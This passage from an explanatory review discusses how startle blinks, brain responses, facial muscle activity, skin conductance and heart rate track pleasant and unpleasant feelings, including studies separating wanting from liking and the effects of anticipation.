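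The brain's response to the startle probe provides separate evidence. About 300 milliseconds after a noticeable sound, electrodes on the scalp pick up a positive wave known as the P3 or P300. Researchers treat its size as a sign of how much attention the sound received. Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues (1997), in *Probe P3 and blinks*, measured the blink and the P3 to the same noises. The blink was larger during unpleasant pictures than pleasant ones, but the P3 was smaller during both than during neutral pictures. Both patterns continued when people only imagined the pictures.

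The group then tested whether the results depended on what people did with the noise (Cuthbert, Schupp and colleagues, 1998, *Probing affective pictures*). They showed 54 pictures to 40 students. During each picture, the students heard either a startling burst of noise or a tone too soft to startle them. Half the students were told to ignore the sounds. The other half had to remember each sound and press a button to show whether the next one matched it. The table gives the average responses in microvolts, with the P3 measured at the top of the head.

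| Response | Pleasant pictures | Neutral pictures | Unpleasant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink, noise ignored | 102.1 | 109.9 | 118.5 |
| Blink, noise attended | 105.9 | 111.8 | 120.3 |
| P3, noise ignored | 9.3 | 17.1 | 11.5 |
| P3, noise attended | 12.1 | 17.1 | 10.6 |
| P3, tone ignored | 7.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| P3, tone attended | 8.5 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

The blink grew steadily from pleasant to neutral to unpleasant states, by about 8 percent of the neutral value at each step when people ignored the noise and slightly less when they attended to it. But the P3 was largest in neutral states. If the blink merely reflected how much attention was left for the noise, it should have been largest there too. The P3 was also smaller in pleasant and unpleasant states when the sound was a soft tone, which set off no reflex, so this reduction does not depend on being startled.

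This is good evidence that attention alone doesn't produce the valence effect, but weaker evidence that attention can't disrupt it. Cuthbert and colleagues cite a preliminary analysis in which the effect survived even when people had to react to the noise itself as fast as they could. In at least one later experiment, though, using the noise as a cue for a movement seemed to eliminate the effect.

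### The 2026 study of brain responses

The blink follows valence and the P3 follows arousal, but only roughly. Long, Hou and Zhou (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of emotion-modulated startle reflexes*, showed 240 pictures to Chinese students and analyzed recordings from 27 of them. For half of the pictures, a 105-decibel noise sounded four seconds after the picture appeared. The P3 to the noise averaged 10.4 µV during neutral pictures, 9.4 during pleasant ones and 8.3 during unpleasant ones. The P3 during unpleasant pictures differed reliably from the P3 during the other two kinds, while the difference between pleasant and neutral narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A slower brain wave that followed the P3 showed the same order.

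The pleasant and unpleasant pictures had the same average arousal rating, 5.84, so a measure of arousal alone shouldn't have differed between them. Long and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant pictures took up more attention. This fits their recordings from before the noise, in which the slow wave that follows an absorbing picture averaged 5.4 µV for unpleasant pictures and 1.8 µV for pleasant ones. They also cite an earlier study in which pleasant pictures reduced the P3 most. The P3 probably depends on how absorbing a particular set of pictures is, which usually but not always increases with arousal.

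Despite its title, the study can't show how emotion changed the reflex, because the researchers didn't record the activity of the eyelid muscle. They estimated that they would have needed about 44 participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. The noise always came at the same moment, so participants may also have learned when to brace for it.

The N100, a negative brain wave about 100 milliseconds after a sound, may be more closely related to the blink than the later P300 is. Cuthbert and colleagues found that the N100 to the startling noise was larger during unpleasant pictures than pleasant ones, but only in students attending to the noise. Nelson and colleagues (2015) found that when people were under threat of shock, the size of their startle response correlated with the N100 but not with the P300. A defensive state may therefore make the brain react more strongly to the noise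 itself, as well as making the reflex easier to set off.

### Why the timing of the noise matters

*Postauricular reflexes elicited by soft acoustic clicks and loud noise probes* (Aaron and Benning, 2016) summarizes how a picture's effect on the blink changes over the few seconds after it appears. At first the blink is larger than usual, whatever the picture shows. Then it becomes smaller during pleasant and unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, because pleasant and unpleasant pictures take up more attention. After that, it becomes larger during unpleasant pictures in particular.

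The middle stage resembles a well-known effect called prepulse inhibition. A weak stimulus just before a startle probe makes the reflex smaller, even the first time someone experiences the pair, so it doesn't depend on learning. The weak stimulus, or prepulse, can be a sound, a touch or something seen. In people, the effect appears when the gap is between about 30 and 300 milliseconds. One explanation is that the brain briefly shields its processing of the first stimulus from interruption by the second. Gómez-Nieto and colleagues give the usual formula:

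*prepulse inhibition (%) = 100 − 100 × (startle with prepulse ÷ startle without it)*

In a hypothetical example, a noise alone produces a blink of 100 µV and the same noise after a faint click produces one of 60 µV, an inhibition of 40 percent. A change of this size would obscure the differences of about 8 percent in Cuthbert's experiment.

A picture that suddenly appears on a screen can act as a prepulse, a stimulus that comes shortly before the startling noise and reduces the blink. People who attend to a prepulse show a greater reduction than people who ignore it when the gap before the noise is 120 milliseconds, but not when it is 60. If the noise sounds a fifth of a second after a picture of an attacking dog appears, the blink can therefore be smaller than it would be for a picture of a chair, because the dog draws more attention. An experimenter who takes a smaller blink as a sign of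 pleasant feeling would then wrongly conclude that the viewer found the dog pleasant.

Waiting slightly longer doesn't solve the problem, because a prepulse more than half a second before the noise can enlarge the blink instead, and attention increases this effect too. *In Your Face* (2017) used pictures of emotional faces and found a larger blink after a long gap than after a short one. The effect of each expression also depended on the gap and on which way the face was turned. Experimenters therefore usually wait a few seconds before playing the noise. Cuthbert's noises came 2.5 to 5 seconds after the picture appeared, and Kaye and colleagues used a similar range.

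The delay is easy to arrange with a still photograph but harder with a film or a conversation, where something new may happen at any moment and act as another prepulse. Researchers can spread many probes over a long period and average the results, but the blink needs time to recover between probes. Walla recommends at least 40 to 50 seconds, which allows only four or five probes in a four-minute experience.

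### Strong feelings and calm ones

The valence effect also depends heavily on arousal. In a 2001 study by Bradley and colleagues, the blink was larger during several kinds of unpleasant picture, including pollution, mutilation and attacks, and the more arousing people found a kind of picture, the larger the blink. The effect was even narrower in *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement* (2010), where only erotic couples reduced the blink among pleasant pictures, and only threats and mutilations enlarged it among unpleasant ones. The same kinds of picture produced the strongest slow brain waves in *Brain processes in emotional perception*, by Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues (2004).

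Researchers sometimes write that arousal doesn't affect the blink. That is true in the sense that arousal alone doesn't push it in either direction. But arousal seems to determine how much valence can move it. A rough model multiplies the two:

*change in blink = −k × valence × arousal*

Here valence runs from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), arousal runs from 0 to 1, and k is the largest possible change in the blink. If k is 10 percent, an elated person with a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.9 would blink 7.2 percent less strongly than usual. A contented person with the same valence but an arousal of 0.2 would blink only 1.6 percent less strongly. On a blink of 80 µV, that is a drop of 1.3 µV, which would be very hard to detect amid the ordinary variation between blinks. A researcher would therefore probably find a response only in the elated person, even though both people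 feel equally good.

The model may even overestimate the effect of calm feelings, because the blink might not change at all until a feeling is fairly strong. Dunning and colleagues tested this by blending photographs of six men's neutral and angry faces into expressions that were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent angry. Their 52 participants rated each step as angrier than the one before, but the blink was larger than for neutral faces only when the face was fully angry. Faces are generally less arousing than scenes of violence, so Dunning and colleagues suggest that the blink may respond gradually to strong stimuli but in an all-or-nothing way to mild ones.

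That interpretation needs some caution because the participants rated how angry the faces looked, not how they felt, and a person can recognize anger in a photograph without being upset by it. The angriest faces also had an effect only in the second half of the session, which is odd if the blink has a fixed threshold.

The appetitive reaction may depend on people knowing what they are looking at, while a defensive reaction may need only a glimpse of a threat. This could also make pleasant states harder to detect than unpleasant ones. Reagh and Knight, in *Negative, but not positive emotional images modulate the startle response*, flashed pictures for 17 milliseconds and covered each with another image so that people didn't consciously see it. Unpleasant pictures still changed the startle response, but pleasant ones did not.

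### A reflex behind the ear

A smaller startle blink is an indirect sign of pleasure, because safety and distraction can also shrink it. The postauricular reflex is a more direct sign. The muscle behind each ear, which once pulled the ear back, still twitches faintly in people after a sudden sound, and pleasant pictures make this twitch larger. *Methods for Evaluating Emotions Evoked by Food Experiences* cites a study in which pictures of appetizing, neutral and disgusting food changed the postauricular reflex and the startle blink in opposite directions. Motivational priming predicts this pattern if the ear reflex is one of the appetitive reactions, although it is less clear why pulling back the ears would help with approaching food.

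Aaron and Benning studied the postauricular reflex in 90 students, using both loud noises and soft clicks. The clicks set off the reflex without causing a startle blink, so researchers can measure it without repeatedly exposing people to an unpleasant noise. The reflex was larger during pictures of food and nurturing scenes than during neutral pictures. It may therefore be useful for measuring calmer kinds of pleasure, because nurturing scenes are probably less exciting than the erotic pictures that seem to be needed to shrink the blink.

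Timing is also less of a problem for the postauricular reflex. The reflex grew during the first half-second of any picture, but it was larger for pleasant pictures than for neutral ones throughout viewing, and the difference was greatest in the second half. A badly timed probe would therefore weaken the result but not reverse it.

Aaron and Benning also examined internal consistency, or how well a person's responses to different kinds of pictures of the same valence agreed with one another. For both reflexes, changes from neutral pictures were more consistent than raw response sizes. They take this as a sign that the change scores reflect a general appetitive or defensive reaction, rather than a reaction to food or babies in particular.

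## Do these measures tell pleasant from unpleasant better than skin conductance and heart rate?

Skin conductance and heart rate are easier to record than facial EMG, and unlike the startle blink, they don't require sudden loud noises. Facial EMG and the startle blink are therefore worth the extra trouble only if they distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states better.

These measures clearly tell pleasant from unpleasant better than skin conductance does. A Spanish group recorded the blink and skin conductance while 45 people looked at 54 pictures. Skin conductance responses averaged 0.084 during unpleasant pictures, 0.080 during pleasant ones and 0.041 during neutral ones (on a logarithmic scale based on microsiemens, the usual unit). From these figures, one can tell that a picture was exciting, but not whether it was a nude or a mutilated body. The blink did differ between pleasant and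 unpleasant pictures, averaging 53.1 during unpleasant ones, 50.1 during neutral ones and 46.8 during pleasant ones on the standardized scale, where 10 points are one standard deviation.

That is a modest separation. If blink sizes follow a bell curve, a blink during an unpleasant picture will be larger than one from the same person during a pleasant picture about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

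### Comparing the measures in the same people

*Looking at pictures* (Lang, Greenwald and colleagues, 1993) is the classic comparison. Participants saw 21 pictures for six seconds each while the researchers recorded corrugator and zygomaticus activity, heart rate and skin conductance. They also rated the pictures and could look at them again for as long as they liked, which gave a measure of interest. The study did not measure the startle blink.

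The researchers ranked the pictures from 1 to 21 by each person's own ratings, once for valence and once for arousal, then averaged the responses at each rank across people. This method allows for people reacting differently to the same picture. For example, the picture at rank 21 for arousal might be an attacking dog for one person and an erotic couple for another.

Skin conductance correlated 0.81 with arousal, while facial muscle activity varied with valence. According to *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, corrugator activity fell as pictures became more pleasant, but zygomaticus activity followed a U-shaped curve, as it did in Gjoreski's recordings.

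Skin conductance responses tended to be larger for less pleasant pictures (r = −0.52 with valence). Differences in arousal don't easily explain this, because the valence and arousal ratings had almost no linear relationship (r = −0.05). But an earlier study by the same laboratory had not found a link between skin conductance and valence, so the link may depend on the pictures.

Lang and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain why some measures rise and fall together. A measure's loading on a factor works like a correlation between the two. Pleasantness ratings, heart rate and activity in both facial muscles loaded on one factor, valence, which accounted for 36 percent of the variation. Arousal ratings, interest ratings, viewing time and skin conductance loaded on the other, arousal, which accounted for another 31 percent.

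The Spanish group later ran a similar analysis that included the startle blink but not the facial muscles. The table compares the loadings.

| Measure | Valence factor, 1993 | Arousal factor, 1993 | Valence factor, Spain | Arousal factor, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence ratings | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| Arousal ratings | 0.15 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.92 |
| Skin conductance | −0.37 | 0.74 | −0.32 | 0.81 |
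| Heart rate | 0.79 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Startle blink size | – | – | −0.92 | 0.02 |

In this analysis, the blink was strongly related to valence, and in both analyses skin conductance was related mainly to arousal. But the pleasant and unpleasant pictures in Spain were all highly arousing, so the result can't show whether the blink also tracks valence when people feel calm. Both analyses also used the average response to each picture, so they describe how responses differ between pictures, which may not match how one person's responses differ from moment to moment.

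### Why heart rate is harder to interpret

Heart rate loaded on the valence factor in the 1993 study but on the arousal factor in the Spanish study, although both research groups scored it as the highest point in the last three seconds of each picture. The startle probes may have contributed to the difference. In the Spanish study, they sounded during those three seconds on two-thirds of the trials, and a loud noise can itself change heart rate.

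Heart rate also responds to a picture in stages. In the Spanish recordings, it fell by up to 5.5 beats per minute in the first three seconds, then rose to 3.4 beats above its starting rate in the last three. Averaging over a long period can therefore hide the response. Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, suspected this was why earlier experiments had found no effect of emotional slides on heart rate.

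To avoid the problem, they measured heart rate second by second. They analyzed data from 20 male students who viewed 25 slides, including ones of nude women, landscapes and people with severe burns. Heart rate rose for slides that the men found very pleasant and fell for unpleasant ones, while skin conductance responses were largest for the most pleasant and most unpleasant slides. A hidden camera filmed the men's faces, and judges who watched the videotapes gave pleasantness ratings that followed the men's own. Cacioppo's judges had failed at a similar task, but his pictures were milder.

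Attention also slows the heart. Winton and colleagues cite a 1973 study in which the heart slowed more for pictures that were less pleasant and for pictures that attracted more attention. A slower heart might therefore mean that a picture upsets someone or just interests them. The direction of the change can also depend on how strong an unpleasant stimulus is. The heart slows more as a simple tone gets louder, but speeds up when the tone is painfully loud.

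Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, showed 96 pictures of people to 27 students. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures had similar arousal ratings. Heart rate fell by an average of 1.76 beats per minute during unpleasant pictures, 0.87 during pleasant ones and 0.81 during neutral ones. It therefore distinguished unpleasant pictures from the others, as in the group's 2001 study, but not pleasant from neutral. Skin conductance rose more for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones.

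Skin conductance and heart rate can diverge because different branches of the nervous system control them. Palm sweating depends on the sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for action. Animal experiments suggest that the slowing of the heart in fear comes mainly from the parasympathetic branch, which generally calms the body.

In the same study, Bradley and colleagues matched their pictures for brightness and found that the pupil widened for both pleasant and unpleasant ones, which indicates that pupil widening measures arousal rather than valence. Hess and Polt had reported in 1960 that pupils widened for pleasant pictures and narrowed for unpleasant ones, but that early research used as few as five people and five pictures, and others had trouble repeating it.

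Heart rate therefore carries some information about valence, at least while people sit still and look at pictures. But the difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures in the 2008 study was only 0.9 beats per minute, which movement or speech could easily obscure.

### What the pictures show

Two unpleasant pictures can also produce quite different responses, as the 2001 study by Bradley's group found for the blink. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* separated the subject of a picture from its emotional intensity. The picture's subject affected every measure except heart rate. Blink size, skin conductance and corrugator activity increased with intensity, by an amount that depended on the subject.

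A larger response to one unpleasant picture than to another therefore doesn't show that the person found it more unpleasant.

### Why averages correlate so well

The correlation of 0.81 between skin conductance and arousal describes averages across people. Lang and colleagues also looked at individuals, and found a positive correlation in 77 percent of them but a statistically significant one in only 33 percent, even with a lenient one-tailed test that counted any correlation above 0.37 as significant. If skin conductance were unrelated to arousal, about 50 percent of people would still have had a positive correlation by chance, and about 5 percent a significant one. So the relationship is real, but 21 pictures were not enough to detect it in most people.

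An imaginary example shows how averages can hide this. Four people each rank five pictures from least arousing (1) to most arousing (5). The table gives their skin conductance responses in hundredths of a microsiemens.

| Arousal rank | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
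| 5 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation with rank | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The average response rises with each step in arousal, but no individual's responses do. Ben responds less to the most arousing picture than to the three in the middle, and Ana responds more to the least arousing picture than to the next three. Each person's responses combine the same weak upward trend with a lot of other variation. Averaging across people keeps the trend and cancels out the other variation.

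With real data the canceling is incomplete, but it improves as the group grows. If everyone has the same correlation *r* and the rest of the variation is independent from person to person, the correlation for averages across *n* people is approximately:

*correlation of averages = r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) ÷ n)*

The percentages from 1993 would fit a typical individual correlation of about 0.24. For a group of 60, roughly the size of that study, the formula then gives a correlation of 0.89 for the group's averages. The actual figure was 0.81, probably in part because people differ more than the formula assumes. So we should expect a strong correlation for averages even when arousal explains only about 6 percent of the variation in one person's responses (0.24 squared).

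The high correlations are still useful for comparing averages, as when a researcher records skin conductance in a large group to learn which of two films excites audiences more. But they don't mean that one viewer's skin conductance will show which scenes excited her. The same caution applies to the correlations between facial muscle activity and valence. In a 1993 study, ratings and facial muscle activity agreed in significantly more women than men, so the averages represented some people better than others.

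### Do similar feelings produce similar responses?

Averaging is harmless if the variation it removes is noise, such as a stray movement or a lapse in attention. But the body may also respond differently to events that feel equally good or bad, and averaging would then remove part of what researchers want to understand.

*Intraindividual Variability Matters for the Correspondence Between Subjective Arousal, Valence, and Physiological Responses* (Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues, 2026) compares two views of how feelings relate to bodily responses. The fingerprint hypothesis predicts that events that feel similar to a person will produce similar responses. Lang's account of the appetitive and defensive systems fits this view, because the same systems produce both the feeling and the response. The populations hypothesis predicts that responses will vary even when feelings are similar, because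 the body prepares for what the situation is likely to require. For example, someone frightened by an approaching dog may need to run, while someone equally frightened by a medical letter needs to sit and read.

The researchers reanalyzed recordings from two samples, of 695 and 64 people. For the larger sample, the skin conductance analysis covered 483 people, and the main individual analysis of the blink covered about 400. Participants in this sample viewed 36 pictures twice, with startle probes on half the trials, and rated the pictures afterward. Those in the smaller sample also listened to sounds and imagined emotional scenes.

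Instead of correlating blinks with ratings directly, Koppold and colleagues compared pairs of trials. With 36 trials there are 630 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how similar the two blinks were:

*similarity = a constant − the difference between the two blinks*

This gives a table, or matrix, of similarities for each person. The researchers made a second matrix from the person's valence ratings and correlated the two. If the fingerprint hypothesis is right, pairs with similar ratings should also have similar blinks. The researchers called this the nearest neighbors model.

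An "Anna Karenina" model was used for the populations hypothesis, named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are alike and unhappy ones differ. The model predicts that blinks will be similar during pleasant pictures and varied during unpleasant ones. For skin conductance, a reversed version predicts similar responses to calm pictures and varied responses to arousing ones.

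The table gives the matrix correlations for the larger sample. For the first column, the researchers averaged people's responses before comparing trials. For the second, they compared trials within each person and then averaged the correlations.

| Measure and model | Responses averaged first | Each person analyzed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Blink and valence, nearest neighbors | 0.69 | 0.004 |
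| Blink and valence, Anna Karenina | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Skin conductance and arousal, nearest neighbors | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Skin conductance and arousal, reversed Anna Karenina | −0.06 | 0.048 |

The fingerprint hypothesis does well with averaged responses but very badly with individuals. The Anna Karenina model does better with individuals, although its correlations are tiny too.

These figures are not ordinary correlations between responses and ratings. Suppose someone rates three pictures 2, 3 and 8 for pleasantness, and has blinks of 60, 45 and 48 on the standardized scale. The ordinary correlation is −0.47, so blinks tend to be larger for less pleasant pictures, as expected. But the first two pictures have the most similar ratings and the least similar blinks. The matrix correlation under the nearest neighbors model is −0.5, which counts against the fingerprint hypothesis.

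Matrix correlations also tend to be much smaller than ordinary ones. For data that roughly follow a bell curve, an ordinary correlation of 0.2, positive or negative, would give a nearest neighbors figure of only about 0.035. By the same conversion, 0.004 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.07, which is still very weak but not as close to zero as 0.004. The 0.041 for the blink can't be converted this way because it comes from the Anna Karenina model, which doesn't predict that similar feelings go with similar blinks.

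### What each side can claim

Supporters of the fingerprint hypothesis can point to the averaged responses, which wouldn't produce matrix correlations of 0.69 and 0.55 if responses had no consistent relationship with feelings. They can also attribute the weak individual results to noise. As the example with Ana and Ben shows, a relationship that is the same for everyone can be hard to see in any one person.

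Supporters of the populations hypothesis can reply that noise alone doesn't explain why responses varied more at one end of the scale. The individual Anna Karenina results remained after the researchers controlled for other influences, including each picture's category. For skin conductance, the pattern also appeared in the smaller sample with pictures, sounds and imagined scenes.

But a floor effect is a simpler explanation for some of this pattern. Skin conductance hardly responds to calm pictures, and responses close to zero have less room to differ than larger ones. Koppold and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the similarity at one end. They also note that the populations hypothesis doesn't itself predict more variation at one end than the other. The Anna Karenina model's success therefore only partly supports the hypothesis.

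The evidence on the blink is even weaker. In the smaller sample, its relationship with valence appeared only partly for sounds, and not for pictures or imagined scenes. The startling noise was quieter in that sample (95 decibels instead of 103), and participants did three tasks in a row. Either might have hidden an effect.

The researchers also asked whether averaging individuals' matrices represented typical people better than averaging their responses first. For the blink, individuals' matrices correlated 0.068 on average with the average of the matrices and 0.007 with the matrix based on averaged responses. The researchers take this as strong evidence for preserving variation within individuals. However, they don't describe removing each person from the average before comparing that person with it. If they didn't do this, some agreement is automatic. Even 400 completely unrelated matrices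 would each correlate about 0.05 with their average (1 ÷ √400), so this overlap could account for most of the 0.068.

Showing the same person the same pictures many times would be a better test. If blinks vary as much across repeats of one unpleasant picture as they do across several pictures that the person finds equally unpleasant and arousing, noise is enough to explain the variation. If blinks vary much less across repeats of one picture, the body is responding to something about the pictures besides how pleasant or arousing they feel. The repeats would need careful timing, since both blinks and feelings may weaken with repetition.

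## Do they register liking, or also wanting and anticipation?

Almost all the recordings described so far come from people looking at a picture already on the screen. People also look forward to things, which is different from enjoying them. Wanting is the motivation to get a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Someone queuing for ice cream wants it, but may not like it much once she tastes it. If a relaxed brow can come from either wanting or liking, it doesn't show that someone is enjoying herself.

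### Rats that liked sugar but didn't want it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount the experiments that changed this view. Berridge judged rats' pleasure from their reactions to tastes. Infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. A rat that likes a taste repeatedly sticks out its tongue and sometimes licks its paws, while a rat that dislikes it gapes, shakes its head or rubs its chin.

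Researchers send the liquid straight into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to approach the food or decide to eat it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that how much a rat chooses to eat depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure. The rat's reaction to the liquid is therefore a purer sign of liking than the amount it eats.

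Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting rewards but not for liking them. Berridge's group destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of rats. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they still licked normally when sugar water reached their mouths. They should have lost this liking reaction if dopamine caused pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped when they tasted it. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more without increasing their liking reactions.

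Liking seems to depend more on other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected an opioid drug into a small region at the base of rats' brains, and the rats showed more liking reactions to weak sugar water. These reactions did not appear before the sugar water arrived, so the drug wasn't just causing mouth movements by itself. The same drug slightly reduced liking reactions when the researchers injected it further to the side.

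Some human evidence also suggests that wanting and liking are separate. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, may be apathetic about rewards and yet rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else. People can also want something without knowing it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press a button for salt water or a button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. People's own ratings may therefore understate how much they want something.

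### Blocking dopamine and opioids in people

Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, adapted this approach to people by measuring facial EMG instead of rats' tongue movements. Of their 131 healthy volunteers, 42 took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 44 took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

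Three hours later, the volunteers tasted three kinds of milk with different amounts of chocolate flavor but the same sugar and fat. They also felt an experimenter of their own sex stroke their forearm at three speeds, from behind a curtain. They ranked the milks and the speeds, and the main task offered them their first or second choice of each. Most of the 80 trials went as follows:

1. A picture showed for three seconds which reward was on offer, and the volunteer rated how much they wanted it.
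2. The volunteer squeezed a handgrip for four seconds. A harder squeeze gave a better chance of getting that reward instead of their least favorite.
3. A second picture showed which reward was coming.
4. The volunteer received the milk or the stroking, rested for five seconds and rated how much they liked it.

Amisulpride and naltrexone both made people work less for food. Volunteers on the placebo squeezed at 80 percent of their maximum strength, compared with 75 percent on amisulpride and 74 percent on naltrexone. Both drugs also made people frown more before the squeeze when food was on offer. Corrugator activity averaged 110 percent of its baseline on the placebo, 119 percent on amisulpride and 120 percent on naltrexone. Neither drug reliably changed effort or frowning when the reward was stroking.

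Once the reward arrived, only naltrexone had a detectable effect. On the placebo, zygomaticus activity rose by 5.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in liking. On naltrexone it fell by 7.9 points, so people smiled less at the rewards they liked more. This matches the animal research, in which blocking opioids reduces liking reactions. The overall difference between the drug groups narrowly missed significance after Korb and colleagues corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.09), but a Bayesian analysis supported the difference between naltrexone and the placebo.

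The experiment is less informative about whether blocking dopamine leaves liking unchanged. The corresponding figure for amisulpride, a rise of 0.6 points, did not differ reliably from the figure for the placebo or naltrexone. The dose was also near the bottom of the range that blocks dopamine's effects, and Korb and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect small effects.

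Neither drug changed the volunteers' ratings of wanting or liking. For liking, a statistical model that ignored the drugs predicted the ratings far better than one that included them. People on naltrexone smiled less at their favorite rewards but said they enjoyed them just as much. The drug may have dulled their pleasure without their noticing, or it may have changed their expressions and left the pleasure intact. The cocaine experiment makes it plausible that people can be wrong about what they want, but it is less plausible that they would be wrong about whether they are enjoying chocolate milk.

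A later study of stroking, *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, used morphine, which stimulates opioid receptors. Morphine had no significant effect on either facial muscle, before or during the reward. This is reason for caution about the naltrexone result, although stroking produced weaker facial reactions than food in Korb's experiment.

### The brow relaxes for wanting too

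Apart from the drug effects, when a reward was only on offer, volunteers' brows relaxed more if they wanted it more, and also if they later squeezed harder to get it. This is a problem for treating a relaxed brow as a sign of enjoyment.

The table shows how much muscle activity changed at each stage for each one-standard-deviation increase in the volunteer's own ratings of wanting (before the reward) or liking (during and after it). Changes are in percentage points of baseline.

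| Stage | Corrugator | Zygomaticus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on offer, before the squeeze | −2.8 with wanting | +5.6 with wanting for food; no rise for stroking |
| Reward announced, after the squeeze | No reliable change | +6.8 with wanting (p = 0.08) |
| Reward delivered | No reliable change | With liking: +5.7 on placebo, +0.6 on amisulpride, −7.9 on naltrexone |
| Rest afterward | −23.2 with liking for food; −5.6 for stroking (not significant) | No reliable change |

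The first two rows can't reflect liking for the milk itself, because it hadn't arrived yet, but they might reflect the pleasure of looking forward to it. Korb and colleagues favor this interpretation, and suggest that the extra frowning on both drugs came from a reduction in anticipated pleasure. The journal's reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, thought that the frowning might instead reflect frustration.

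The amisulpride result gives some reason to think that wanting affects the brow. Amisulpride blocks dopamine, so it should reduce wanting if dopamine works in people as it does in rats. The drug increased frowning before the reward. However, the volunteers never rated how pleasant the waiting felt, so the experiment can't separate wanting a reward from enjoying the prospect of it.

Recording after the reward arrives gives better evidence of liking, particularly in the corrugator, whose activity fell much more steeply as liking increased after a drink than as wanting increased before one. Recording during delivery is less useful for food because drinking moves the face. Zygomaticus activity averaged 265 percent of baseline while volunteers received milk and 125 percent while they received stroking. Movement interferes less in the five seconds after swallowing.

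A person may already want more of a food while eating it. Sato, Minemoto and colleagues recorded people eating gels of various flavors and textures (*Facial EMG Correlates of Subjective Hedonic Responses During Food Consumption*, 2020). Corrugator activity was lower when people gave higher ratings of liking or of wanting, as a follow-up study reports (Sato, Ikegami and colleagues, *Brow and Masticatory Muscle Activity Senses Subjective Hedonic Experiences during Food Consumption*, 2021). People usually want more of what they like, so the two are hard to separate during a meal. A better test would use cases where they diverge, such as when someone loves the last bite of a dessert but is too full to want more.

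### Larger blinks while waiting for something good

Anticipation is a worse problem for the startle blink, because it can reverse the usual pattern. In 2001, Sabatinelli, Bradley and Lang tested men who were very afraid of snakes. A light signaled for six seconds whether the next picture would show a snake, an erotic scene or a household object, then the picture appeared for six seconds. While waiting, the men blinked more strongly before both snakes and erotica than before household objects. The blinks differed by valence only once the picture appeared, when they became larger for snakes and smaller for erotica.

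An experimenter who didn't know about the lights might conclude from the large blinks that the men dreaded the erotic pictures. Motivational priming, the idea that pleasant states weaken defensive reflexes, doesn't obviously explain the large blinks.

Bradley, Zlatar and Lang (2018), in *Startle reflex modulation during threat of shock and threat of reward*, tested whether the same thing happens with money. They told 49 students that they might receive an electric shock while a light of one color was on, but not while a light of another color was on. They told another 48 students the same thing about a harmless vibration on the wrist, which would mean they had won $20. Each group received only one shock or prize, halfway through.

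Blinks were larger when a shock was possible and, to a lesser extent, when money was possible. Yet the students waiting for money rated the wait as pleasant, at 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Bradley and colleagues suggest that people expecting anything important become more alert to their surroundings, and so react more strongly to a sudden noise.

The students also saw pictures during some of these periods. Pleasant pictures still made their blinks smaller, whether they were waiting for a shock or for money, but unpleasant pictures no longer produced larger blinks than neutral ones. Both the picture and the expected outcome can therefore affect the same blink, so a researcher who knows only about the picture may misread it.

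### Experiments that disagree

Waiting for something pleasant doesn't always enlarge the blink. In *Appetitive vs. Aversive conditioning in humans*, a signal for food made hungry people's blinks smaller. Bradley and colleagues point out that the food in that experiment came reliably, while the prize in their own study was only a possibility. The hungry participants also had to pick a snack from a jar, and preparing to move can shrink the blink.

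Pastor, Poy and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Reactivity during Anticipation and Perception of Affective Pictures*, found smaller blinks before both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than before neutral ones. Their 113 female students had to work out for themselves which shape signalled which kind of picture. On the standardized scale, blinks averaged 50.4 before erotic pictures, 50.2 before threatening ones and 51.8 before household objects. Once the pictures appeared, the averages were 47.3, 51.9 and 50.9, close to the usual pattern. Pastor and colleagues suspect that thinking about the shapes left less attention for the noise. But blinks followed the same pattern in the few students who hadn't worked out what the shapes meant as in those who had, which fits that explanation only loosely.

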